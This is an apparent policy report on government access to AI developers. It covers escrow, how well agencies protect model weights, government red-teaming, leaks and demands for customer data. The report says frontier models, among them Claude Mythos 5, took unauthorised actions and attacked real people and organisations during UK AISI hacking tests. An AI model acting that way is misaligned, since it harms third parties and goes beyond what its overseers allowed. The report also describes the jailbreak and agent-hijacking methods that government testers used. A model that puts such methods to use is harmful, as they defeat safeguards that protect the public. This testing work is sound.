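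One objection to police access is that it would reverse an important improvement in security. Many services create a new key for each conversation and delete it afterwards, so a thief who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. Under key escrow, the usual proposal for police access, each message carries an extra copy of its key, locked so that an official master key can open it. Anyone who stole the master key could read every message they had recorded, however old. With some common forms of encryption, they could also forge messages.

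They also objected that government access would make software more complex. Every new feature can interact with others in ways its designers did not foresee, and hundreds of thousands of developers would have had to add this one. Police would mostly use it in secret, which would make it harder to test. Phone companies had already struggled with a simpler version. When the NSA examined telephone switches built to allow legal wiretaps, it found security problems in every one submitted.

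Finally, the master keys would attract thieves. Security engineers normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several people, but police wanted data quickly, which would make both precautions impractical. The paper cites the OPM theft as an example of the harm done when many organisations depend on one insecure institution. It also notes that Chinese hackers had broken into Google's database of surveillance targets.

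The paper analysed its authors' own version of what officials wanted, because law enforcement had not published a detailed proposal. The authors acknowledged this weakness. A cleverer design might avoid some of their objections, though they had found major flaws in every openly proposed escrow scheme they knew of in 1997.

### How law-enforcement officials replied

On 8 July 2015, two days after the date on the paper's first version, Deputy Attorney General Yates and FBI Director Comey presented the government's case to the Senate. Their statement, *Going Dark* (Yates and Comey, 2015), did not mention the paper. They said they wanted no new surveillance powers, only the ability to carry out orders that judges had already approved. In their main example, a truck driver kidnapped and repeatedly assaulted his girlfriend, then claimed she had consented. Police obtained a warrant for his phone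 and found a video that disproved his claim. Yates and Comey argued that the jury might never have seen this evidence if the driver had been the only person able to unlock the phone.

They cited CALEA as a precedent. Congress passed that law in 1994 to address a similar problem with digital phone networks, and it required companies to build in a means of access. Comey had argued elsewhere that designing access from the start would be safer than improvising it later. According to Techdirt (2015), which was critical of the hearings, he also doubted the experts' claim that secure access was too hard, because he had faith in American ingenuity.

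Yates and Comey made a good case that lost evidence harms people, and a judge's approval limits abuse by officials. But it does not stop a thief who has stolen a key, so their testimony left the technical objection largely unanswered. They admitted that they had no "silver bullet" and had not decided whether to seek a law. CALEA looks like a worse precedent since the Salt Typhoon hack. EPIC reports that the FBI responded by advising Americans to use end-to-end encrypted messages, which phone companies cannot read.

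### Which objections apply to AI developers?

The paper's point about concentrated targets applies directly to an agency that holds several developers' weights or security records. But the precautions it describes as impractical for police are more realistic for the agency. It can schedule a model evaluation weeks ahead, so it could keep the weights offline and require two or three people to unlock them together.

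The objection about deleted keys applies to customer data if a government makes a developer keep chats it would otherwise delete. It does not apply to weights, because a developer already has to keep those, and risk their theft, for as long as it offers the model.

How much complexity government access adds depends on whether the developer has to build something permanent. A visiting team that reads code on the developer's machines for two weeks and then loses its accounts leaves no new way in. An interface that lets an agency run white-box tests at any time would leave one, and so would a government-ordered shutdown control. An intruder who reached the control could turn off the model for every customer. But either system would involve a handful of developers and perhaps one agency per country, far fewer than the thousands of police forces in the encryption debate.

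Government custody of model weights can cause lasting harm even without a permanent access channel, because an intruder who copies the complete set once has the whole model. An intruder in a wiretap system, by comparison, gets the communications that pass through it only until someone removes him.

Query access falls between an inspection and a permanent channel. A temporary account for a single evaluation resembles an inspection, but CAISI has run dozens of evaluations and also tests models after release. If developers leave its accounts open for convenience, they create a permanent channel that no law requires.

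### How well do agencies protect the models they test or use?

There is little direct evidence, and CAISI and UK AISI have not published independent audits of how they protect unreleased models. In *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said that CAISI lacked the staff and computing power of the large companies. She was talking about its ability to test models, but good security also needs skilled people.

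Agencies that use frontier models disclose little more. In Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, federal technology officials complained that the White House had given them no guidance on adopting Anthropic's Mythos model. Intelligence agencies already had access to the model, but the article does not describe how they protected it.

The FBI's recent record is worrying, although none of its known breaches appears to have involved an AI model:

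- **February 2026.** The bureau found an intruder in an unclassified system that stored surveillance data. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reports that the intruder got in through a third party. The *Wall Street Journal* reported a suspected link to China, which Nextgov/FCW could not confirm.
- **September 2026.** The criminal group ShinyHunters claimed responsibility for stealing data about FBI employees. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stolen FBI data reveals employees’ roles in intelligence and surveillance*, found analysts who worked on China, Russia and electronic surveillance.
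- **November 2026.** The bureau was investigating an apparent hack of its national criminal justice database, according to Associated Press' *FBI Investigating Apparent Hack of Its Key National Criminal Justice Database* (2026).

Stolen staff records could lead to further breaches. Abelson and colleagues warned that the OPM files would give outsiders leverage over government employees for many years. A spy who wanted a developer's secrets could use such records to find an official who handles those secrets and has debts. Some current and former officials told Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues that the removal of senior staff had weakened the FBI's ability to respond to hacks (*FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network*, 2026).

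There appears to be no public record of a model or a developer's secrets leaking from CAISI or UK AISI. That is mildly reassuring, but both bodies are young and might keep a leak secret. The unauthorised access to Mythos in April 2026 reportedly came through a contractor's account, and the reports do not attribute it to a government tester. Testers also cannot leak models they do not receive, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that UK AISI would not get access to the two companies' new models.

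A test can also do damage without leaking anything. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked "real people and organizations" during UK AISI tests. An agency that tests a model's hacking ability with the safeguards off therefore needs to control what the model can reach on the internet.

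## How can government access strengthen security?

An agency that might leak a developer's secrets can also help protect them. Governments can intercept foreign spies' messages, check job applicants against intelligence files and arrest thieves, none of which developers can do themselves. A developer usually has to share something to get this help, but rarely its code or weights.

### What a government can add

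| Help | What the developer shares | Does it require code or weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Which networks, software and suppliers it uses | No |
| Counterintelligence | Suspicions about staff or visitors, door and computer logs | No |
| Background checks | Employees' names and personal histories | No |
| Attack tests on the company's network | Permission to attack | No, though successful testers may reach them |
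| Attack tests on a model's safeguards | Query access, often with safeguards off, and design documents | No |
| Search for a planted behaviour | White-box inspection, training data, change logs | Yes, by inspection |
| Arrest and prosecution | Evidence of the crime | Only if the stolen material is evidence |

Threat intelligence is information about who is planning an attack and how. An intelligence service with access to a foreign hacking group's computers may see the group studying one of a developer's suppliers, or find the developer's own files there. It can then warn the developer, as the FBI warned organisations that Salt Typhoon had shown interest in. Someone at the company needs a security clearance to read a classified warning, unless the agency first removes the secret parts.

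Counterintelligence means finding and stopping foreign spies. An AI developer may notice that an engineer is downloading files unrelated to his work. The FBI may know that the recruiter who keeps buying him dinner works for a foreign intelligence service. Neither fact proves much without the other, so the developer has to be willing to report its suspicions.

Governments can vet a developer's staff more thoroughly than the developer can. Private employers can check criminal records and call former managers, but government investigators can also search intelligence files, and an applicant who lies to them may commit a crime. However, US agencies normally clear only people whose work requires classified information, so a developer cannot get clearances for its whole research staff. Wider vetting would need new rules and would probably exclude some of the foreign researchers whom developers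 employ. It would also miss some insiders, since even people with clearances, such as the NSA contractor Harold Martin, have taken secrets home.

Government hackers know how foreign intelligence services break into networks because they do similar work. They can test a developer's defences without touching the model weights by trying to steal a harmless file that the company has placed beside them.

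### What CAISI and UK AISI found in 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of its voluntary work with the two institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a customer's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's team understand the product's design, and the team later attacked the released version.

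The team found two previously unknown flaws. In some circumstances, these could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems that the agent was using in that session and impersonate the customer on websites where the customer had logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

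UK AISI tested a different kind of protection, the safeguards that stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to develop biological weapons. From May to August 2025 its staff met OpenAI's about once a week. OpenAI gave them:

- prototypes of safeguards it had not yet released
- versions of its models without some of their restrictions
- its internal rules on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger

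It also switched off selected protections, including the system that bans abusive accounts, so that the testers could attack one part at a time.

UK AISI searched for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get past the safeguards for many different harmful requests. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described settings that let harmful material pass in or out without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed the product to close those gaps. OpenAI responded to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or by training its classifiers further. By the end, UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

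Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access. CAISI and AISI tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them models with full, partial and no protection, along with design documents, a record of known weaknesses and the classifiers' live scores, which showed how close each attempt had come to succeeding.

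Government testers got past Anthropic's classifiers with hidden instructions, with coded or disguised text, and by scattering a harmful request among innocent material. They also built a system that improved its own attacks. Anthropic patched the weaknesses involving hidden instructions and improved its detection of disguised text. After one universal jailbreak, it redesigned the safeguards, because a patch for that method would have left similar ones working. Anthropic does not say how many flaws the testers found in total.

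These are the companies' own accounts, and both companies had reason to present the work as a success. The institutes support these accounts in general terms. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements". Neither page includes an independent count of the flaws or test results for the repairs.

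Neither company mentions giving the institutes a copy of its weights or its codebase. The testers found the flaws by using the models, guided by inside information. OpenAI said the extra access let UK AISI find failures that malicious users would have found much harder to discover. Some of those flaws might therefore never have hurt anyone, though criminals can make up for poor information because there are many of them and they can keep trying.

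The tests made the products safer to use and harder to misuse. They did not cover whether a spy could steal either company's model weights, so they are weak evidence that government testing prevents theft.

Private testers could probably have done part of this work. OpenAI already used selected outside testers, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, and the company reports more than 5,000 hours of testing for its biological safeguards across three campaigns. Anthropic pays members of the public who report flaws, which brings in many varied reports, but it relies on specialists for subtler flaws.

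A government can add most when the necessary knowledge is secret. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, on a classifier to detect attempts to use Claude for nuclear weapons work. Anthropic handled the machine learning, drawing on the agency's weapons expertise, which a private tester could not lawfully hold. Anthropic then deployed the classifier on real conversations and reported that early data suggested it worked well.

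A later hacking test by UK AISI exposed a real problem, though it also did harm. During the test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The institute had deliberately given internet access to the model, which was running without its cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three earlier ones in another tester's environment partly to a failure of operational security. It also blames two faults in Anthropic's models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

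### Leaks that did not come through a government

Denying officials access removes one way a developer's secrets could leak, but most known leaks happened in other ways, usually through an employee, a contractor or a weakness in ordinary office systems.

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would let about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company would not release it generally. Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. Fortune (2026) reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location using details of Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, which supplies training data and feedback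 to AI developers.

Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the hackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, a free software tool that another group had already compromised, and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. The people who then found Mythos reportedly gave it simple jobs, such as making websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them. They still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later.

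Anthropic said it had no evidence that the intrusion had affected its core systems or spread beyond the contractor's environment, according to The Next Web. The reports describe people using the model and do not claim that they copied its weights. Anthropic could probably have stopped them without government help by giving the model an address nobody could guess and checking users' identities more strictly.

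The government knew about Mythos, and the NSA was using it later that month, so the case does not directly test what happens when a developer keeps officials out. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials then objected to Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations. They worried about misuse, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many customers without slowing the government's own work. Whatever the motive, the objection may have helped security, because a shorter customer list leaves fewer contractors who might let in someone unauthorised.

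*The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff about the break-in but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. An agency with access to intelligence files might have been able to check that belief.

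### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly recording conversations at the company's San Francisco offices. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has ruled on the allegations. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), on 30 September staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Executives often used the room to discuss unreleased research, product plans and dealings with the government. Prosecutors say cameras filmed the engineer near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there.

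OpenAI called the FBI and dismissed an employee accused of planting a recording device in its offices. In CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, the company says it had no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. The complaint also cites questions about how to build and hide a recorder, which someone typed into a chatbot account linked to his spouse. Prosecutors relied on one person's chatbot records, but no report suggests that they needed OpenAI's codebase or models.

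The case looks less like espionage than it first did. In *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, Constantin (2026) reports that the engineer faces up to five years in prison on a single count, and that prosecutors have not charged him with spying. In November they said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government. A week later they told the court that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer.

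Judge Alex Tse ordered the engineer's release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

OpenAI's own staff found the device. The FBI contributed the criminal investigation and made the arrest nine days later.

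### Other cases at AI companies

The best-documented insider theft was at Google. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* announced charges in 2024 against Linwei Ding, an engineer accused of taking AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade secret theft. In a separate case, the Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* alleges that three engineers conspired to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies, and that confidential data went to Iran.

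Anthropic had another intrusion in October 2026, this time by researchers who reported what they found. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a company called Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. AiSeek is a news summary site and so a weak source. The researchers reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including Slack messages and pay details. Anthropic said its monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that nobody had reached customers' conversations, source code or weights.

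None of these cases involved a leak from a government. They are a biased sample, because companies and prosecutors choose what to announce, and an agency that lost a developer's secrets might classify the loss. But they show that a developer can refuse every official request and still lose valuable information.

### Do developers need help against the strongest states?

The largest developers could afford to match the $1 billion that RAND's highest security level assumes an attacker will spend, but they lack legal power and information. They cannot tap a foreign intelligence officer's phone, recruit an informant inside his agency or expel him from the country, and they may never learn that he has approached one of their employees. A foreign state can also threaten an employee's relatives who live there, which technical defenses cannot prevent. These gaps are the best argument for RAND's view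 that developers will need the state's help.

Developers can still do a lot on their own. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* describes how OpenAI uses AI models to sort almost all security alerts and to search its own systems for excessive permissions and other weaknesses. The company is also investing in isolated networks and stricter access controls. These measures might have prevented several of the leaks above, but they mostly detect activity on the company's own systems, and a foreign intelligence service may do much of its work elsewhere.

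Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities" in an October interview reported by Asianet Newsable. He cited the recording device at OpenAI as evidence of how far people would go, but did not claim that a state was behind it. Prosecutors' statements in November make it a poor example of state espionage. Officials may have better examples that they cannot publish, but outsiders cannot check those.

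Even if developers need the government's help with security, the government can provide it without having a copy of the weights. An agency can warn a developer about a spy, vet its guards, test its network by attacking it, and advise on the design of secure storage for the weights.

Custody could improve security directly if the government's copy replaced a less secure one. If a developer moved an unreleased model from its own data centre to a better-protected government facility, the number of copies would stay the same and thieves would face stronger defences. This arrangement would stop working once the developer wanted to sell the model, because it would need copies on commercial servers to answer customers. The government could also study or use the model without the developer's agreement.

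Some of RAND's experts think no defence would stop a superpower's top-priority operation. If they are right, a second copy adds little to the risk from that superpower, which could steal the first one anyway. But it would still give criminals and weaker states another target.

Government help can also have drawbacks unrelated to theft. A developer that depends on an agency for warnings and clearances will find the agency's next request harder to refuse. It can reduce this problem by agreeing with the agency in writing, before the help begins, on what the agency may see and keep.

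### When help outweighs the risk of a second copy

Nobody has published reliable estimates of the risk that model weights will be stolen, so the figures here are invented. If a developer has a 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and a government agency holds a copy with an independent 5 per cent chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5 per cent.

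Suppose the agency helps the developer in return. To bring the total risk back to 10 per cent, the developer's own risk must fall to a level *d* that satisfies (1 − *d*) × 0.95 = 0.90, which is about 5.3 per cent. The agency would have to remove nearly half of the developer's risk just to offset the risk of holding a copy.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Developer's risk | Government's risk | Chance of at least one theft |
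|---|---|---|---|
| No government involvement | 10% | None | 10% |
| Copy, no help | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| Copy, modest help | 8% | 5% | 12.6% |
| Copy, strong help | 5.3% | 5% | 10% |
| Inspection only, modest help | 8% | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| No copy or inspection, modest help | 8% | None | 8% |
| No copy or inspection, strong help | 5.3% | None | 5.3% |

If the agency takes no copy, even modest help lowers the total risk. Inspection adds some risk because an inspector might remove material, but in this example the help easily outweighs it. Giving the agency a copy improves security only if the agency's help is very effective or its vault is very secure, and only if the developer could not have had the same help without giving up a copy.

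The two risks may also be linked, because a foreign service able to steal from the agency may also steal from the developer in the same year. If half of the agency's thefts fall in years when the developer is robbed too, the chance of at least one theft is 10 + 5 − 2.5 = 12.5 per cent. If all of them do, it is 10 per cent, because the agency's copy is never the only one lost. The overlap makes the second copy look less dangerous only because the developer's defences had already failed.

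An agency can also increase a developer's risk without holding its weights. Suppose the agency keeps only a list of the developer's weak points, with the same 5 per cent chance of losing it, and a thief who has the list raises the developer's risk for that year from 10 to 30 per cent. The developer's average risk becomes (0.95 × 10) + (0.05 × 30) = 11 per cent. If the agency's help cuts the risk in ordinary years to 8 per cent, the average falls to 9.1 per cent, still below the 10 per cent the developer faced alone.

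## What do government demands mean for customers?

A government demand can let officials read what an AI developer's customers typed or uploaded, or it can cut customers off from a service they depend on. Either harm can occur without the other. A warrant for one person's chats leaves the chatbot running for everyone else, and the US government did not ask for anyone's prompts when it restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026.

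### From legal order to disclosure

Police can get only the user data that a developer has kept. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion held by the Global Network Initiative, a group of companies, academics and campaigners concerned with privacy and free expression. Besides prompts and conversations, developers may keep what the system has inferred about the user. An AI agent connected to someone's email or browser may also reach private messages, screenshots and passwords. A government can find a particular person's data only if the company can link it to that person.

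OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. Anthropic's 2025 terms let it keep consumers' chats for up to five years if those consumers allow it to train on the chats. A court can override such schedules. In *The New York Times*' copyright suit, a judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), that duty ended on 26 September, though the newspaper still wanted the company to keep some data from April to September. Although this was a private lawsuit, police with a warrant could have asked for any chat kept because of it.

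Since January, OpenAI has required officials to submit requests through a single online portal (OpenAI, 2026). They must name the responsible officer, the account, the data they want and the period it covers. In the US, OpenAI requires a warrant for prompts, files and answers. A preservation request stops OpenAI from deleting data while officials get the right legal order. Suppose a user deletes a chat on 1 June. If police send a preservation request on 20 June, OpenAI will keep the chat for 90 days, and for another 90 if they ask again. If they wait until 10 July, the chat will probably be gone.

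Courts have not settled whether the American law on stored communications covers every chatbot. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it does, and that it protects the model's answers as well as the user's prompts. Courts have long treated visits to websites as communications, even though a computer is at the other end. Federal agents seem to agree, since the FBI got a warrant for a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. But xAI asks only for "appropriate legal process" in its policy, which might be a subpoena.

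The developer can object to a demand before handing anything over. Anthropic says it rejects or challenges requests that are too broad or vague, and asks agencies to go to the customer instead where possible. Such objections can work. Cybernews' *Reddit defied US and German attempts to unmask users* reports that in early 2026 Reddit challenged four grand jury subpoenas about people who had posted about US immigration enforcement. Reddit said officials withdrew the requests it had resisted or stopped pursuing them.

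OpenAI tells users about a request before disclosing their data, unless the law forbids notice or there are exceptional circumstances, such as danger to someone. When a secrecy order expires, OpenAI tells the user about the request. Notice before disclosure is much more useful, because the user may know that the order names the wrong person or covers letters to a lawyer, and can ask a court to intervene. Under a secrecy order, only the developer can object, and it has less at stake than the user.

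In an emergency, OpenAI may disclose data without a legal order if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. Officials must explain why they have no time to get an order. Criminals can exploit such exceptions by pretending to be police. Reddit received 34 fraudulent requests from people posing as government agencies in the same six months, though some sought the removal of posts rather than data.

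Developers also report users to the authorities without being asked. OpenAI announced that it had contacted authorities about possible violence more than 200 times between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It did not say how many referrals led to arrests or how many were mistaken. In one case, a Brazilian farmer accused of planning to kill his son spent 54 days in custody. The farmer's lawyer says he is not guilty and complains that OpenAI supplied only the man's questions, without ChatGPT's replies. Customers worried about police reading their chats therefore have to consider the developer's own monitoring as well as government demands.

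### The 2025 ChatGPT warrant

The first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data became public in October 2025. An undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations had been talking to the administrator of several child abuse websites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and its replies. The agent did not know the man's name, but OpenAI could search for the account that had produced those exchanges. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) reports that the government asked for his other conversations, names, addresses and payment data, and that OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet in response.

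Abdalla writes that the request helped to solve the case, but *Forbes*, which found the warrant, reported that investigators appeared to have identified their suspect from what he had told the agent about himself.

The warrant was narrow because it quoted prompts and long replies so distinctive that only one account was likely to match. But the same kind of search could produce a list of everyone who asked about, for example, abortion pills or the route of a protest. Lawyers call this a reverse search, because police start with the words and look for suspects. Pfefferkorn points out that OpenAI's rules require a request to identify the account "unambiguously", which should rule out requests for such lists. Nobody outside the company knows whether it would follow that rule if a judge ordered otherwise.

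Google's experience suggests that these requests could multiply. After it began complying with warrants to identify every phone near a crime scene, such warrants grew to more than a quarter of all those it received in the US. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. An AI developer could similarly keep less data, though Abdalla notes that stored conversations help companies to personalise their products and investigate misuse.

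### How often governments ask

| Developer and period | Content requests | Account-data requests | Emergency requests | Requests that led to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 | 54 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 | 209 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 | Not stated |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 9 |

The figures for 2026 come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. The total number of requests rose from 71 to 794 in eighteen months. ChatGPT gained users over that period, and police probably also learned that OpenAI would answer requests.

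Government demands still affect very few accounts relative to the number of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data from 392 accounts, or roughly one for every two million of the approximately 800 million weekly users it claimed at the time. It disclosed some data in response to 83 per cent of content requests, but only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic disclosed data in response to both content requests and seven of the 20 requests for account data. Anthropic does not explain in its report what happened to the other 13. They were not necessarily refusals, since it may have had no matching data or referred the agency to the customer.

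Google's *Global requests for user information* records 236,520 requests in the first half of 2024, up from 12,539 in the second half of 2009, when Google began counting. The 2024 requests concerned 510,794 accounts, and Google disclosed some data in 82 per cent of cases. These figures combine all Google's products, so they do not show how many requests involve its Gemini chatbot. Requests for chatbot data may also grow as police get used to making them.

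American companies can report national-security demands only in broad bands. OpenAI received between 0 and 249 in the second half of 2025, and Anthropic between 0 and 99 in the whole of 2024. Even a small number of orders can cover many accounts. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* shows that fewer than 500 foreign-intelligence orders for content affected at least 33,500 accounts in the first half of 2025. OpenAI also reported fewer than 250 affected accounts, so it had not faced collection on that scale by the end of 2025.

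Businesses face fewer requests than individuals. Microsoft received 27,412 police requests about consumers in the second half of 2025, and 190 about organisations. It tries to redirect the police to the organisation, and disclosed content in 45 of the 190 cases. Google's *Enterprise Cloud requests for customer information* describes a similar practice, which Justice Department policy supports. A company that receives the demand directly can have its own lawyers contest it.

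### What technical protections can prevent

Under **zero retention**, the developer processes a prompt, returns the answer and keeps neither, so it has nothing to hand over if a warrant is served the next day. The order in the *New York Times* case did not affect OpenAI's business customers with zero-retention agreements, because the company had none of their chats stored to preserve. But zero retention depends on the developer keeping its promise, and a government with the necessary legal power could order it to start recording a particular customer's prompts and answers. Zero retention also doesn't protect copies kept elsewhere, such as in the customer's own email.

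**Customer-held encryption keys** protect data that the developer does store, such as uploaded files and chat histories. The developer's systems must request the key each time they open a file. If the customer withdraws it, officials who serve an order on the developer get only scrambled data and have to approach the customer. However, the model can only process unscrambled text, so the developer's computers hold that text at least briefly while the service is running, and someone who controls those computers could copy it. The customer also gains little if a cloud company stores the key and a court can order that company to use it.

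**Confidential computing** deals with that brief exposure. The processor keeps the data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a sealed area that the machine's operator cannot inspect. Before sending a prompt, the customer's device requests a signed statement from the processor of which software is running there, and stops if that software is not on an approved list. This can prevent a curious employee or an intruder from reading prompts while the model processes them. It can also expose a secret government order to install different software, because the signed statement would change, unless the order also covers whoever maintains the approved list. The customer still has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from these sealed areas. If the software inside saves a readable copy afterwards, the government can still obtain that copy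 with a warrant.

A cautious customer would therefore want all three, since each protects data at a time when the others leave it exposed. Together they would also keep the developer from seeing much of what its model is used for, which would make it harder to catch a customer who is planning an attack.

### Lavabit and Apple

These protections don't account for demands about one person that affect everyone who uses the service. Two older cases show how this can happen.

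Lavabit was a small American email company with about 400,000 users. In June 2013 a court ordered it to help the FBI record whom one customer communicated with. The customer was almost certainly Edward Snowden, who had just leaked secret documents from the National Security Agency; his email address appeared in court papers released in 2016. When Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, resisted, the government obtained orders for the company's private keys. Lavabit's connections to all its users depended on the same few keys.

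Prosecutors promised that their equipment would filter out other customers' messages. Levison offered to collect the one customer's data himself, but they wanted it in real time and under their own control. He then handed over the keys as eleven pages of barely legible print. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he provided a usable copy. Levison complied and shut the company down in August, so his customers lost their email service. In 2014 an appeals court upheld the penalty because he had not raised his main arguments in the lower court, so it did not decide whether the government may demand a key that protects every customer.

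The same demand would give the government less today, because web connections now usually discard each session's key. An AI developer's long-term key would not decrypt previously recorded traffic, but whoever held it could impersonate the developer to customers from then on.

*The Washington Post* reported in February 2025 that a secret British order served the month before, called a technical capability notice, required Apple to provide a way to read the encrypted cloud backups of users anywhere in the world. An optional feature called Advanced Data Protection encrypts these backups and keeps the keys only on the customer's own devices. On 21 February Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in the UK and said existing users there would eventually have to switch it off.

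British officials presumably wanted the backups of a few suspects. But Apple could not remove the encryption for suspects alone without building a way in that would work on anyone, so every British customer lost the option to encrypt backups and photographs end to end. Apple now holds the keys to them, and a thief who broke into its systems might get them. Messages in transit and stored passwords are still end-to-end encrypted.

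Apple challenged the notice before a special tribunal, which ruled in April 2025 that the existence of the case could not stay secret. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The *Financial Times* reported in October that the government had served a new notice in September, limited to British users. Apple said then that it still could not offer the feature in the UK. Because such notices are secret, British customers have no reliable way to learn what one requires. A developer that offered confidential computing in Britain could face a similar choice between weakening and withdrawing it.

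### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had released only days earlier. Anthropic switched both off for all customers, presumably because it could not quickly establish every user's nationality. Its other models stayed available.

The government did not publish its evidence. The Los Angeles Times article *Trump’s feud with AI company Anthropic keeps heating up* reports that Anthropic understood officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. It also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's researchers got the model to provide information useful to attackers, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had spoken to officials. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Officials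 also reportedly worried that Chinese users could reach Mythos. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

Anthropic replied that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. Many security experts agreed that the order was a mistake. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that nearly 150 of them signed a letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. Sources told Axios that the jailbreak made Fable write proofs of concept, short programs that show that a flaw is real. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and saw Amazon's findings, said the prompts were meant to support defensive work. She argued that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

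Attackers can use a proof of concept too, so the experts' evidence does not show that the jailbreak was harmless. The experts claimed in their letter that there was no "real risk", which goes beyond the public facts, and some of the signatories worked for companies that wanted the models back. Their objection to the remedy is stronger, because a rule based on nationality excludes a foreign engineer at an American bank but admits an American criminal. The rule also did not cover similar models from other developers, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, pointed out.

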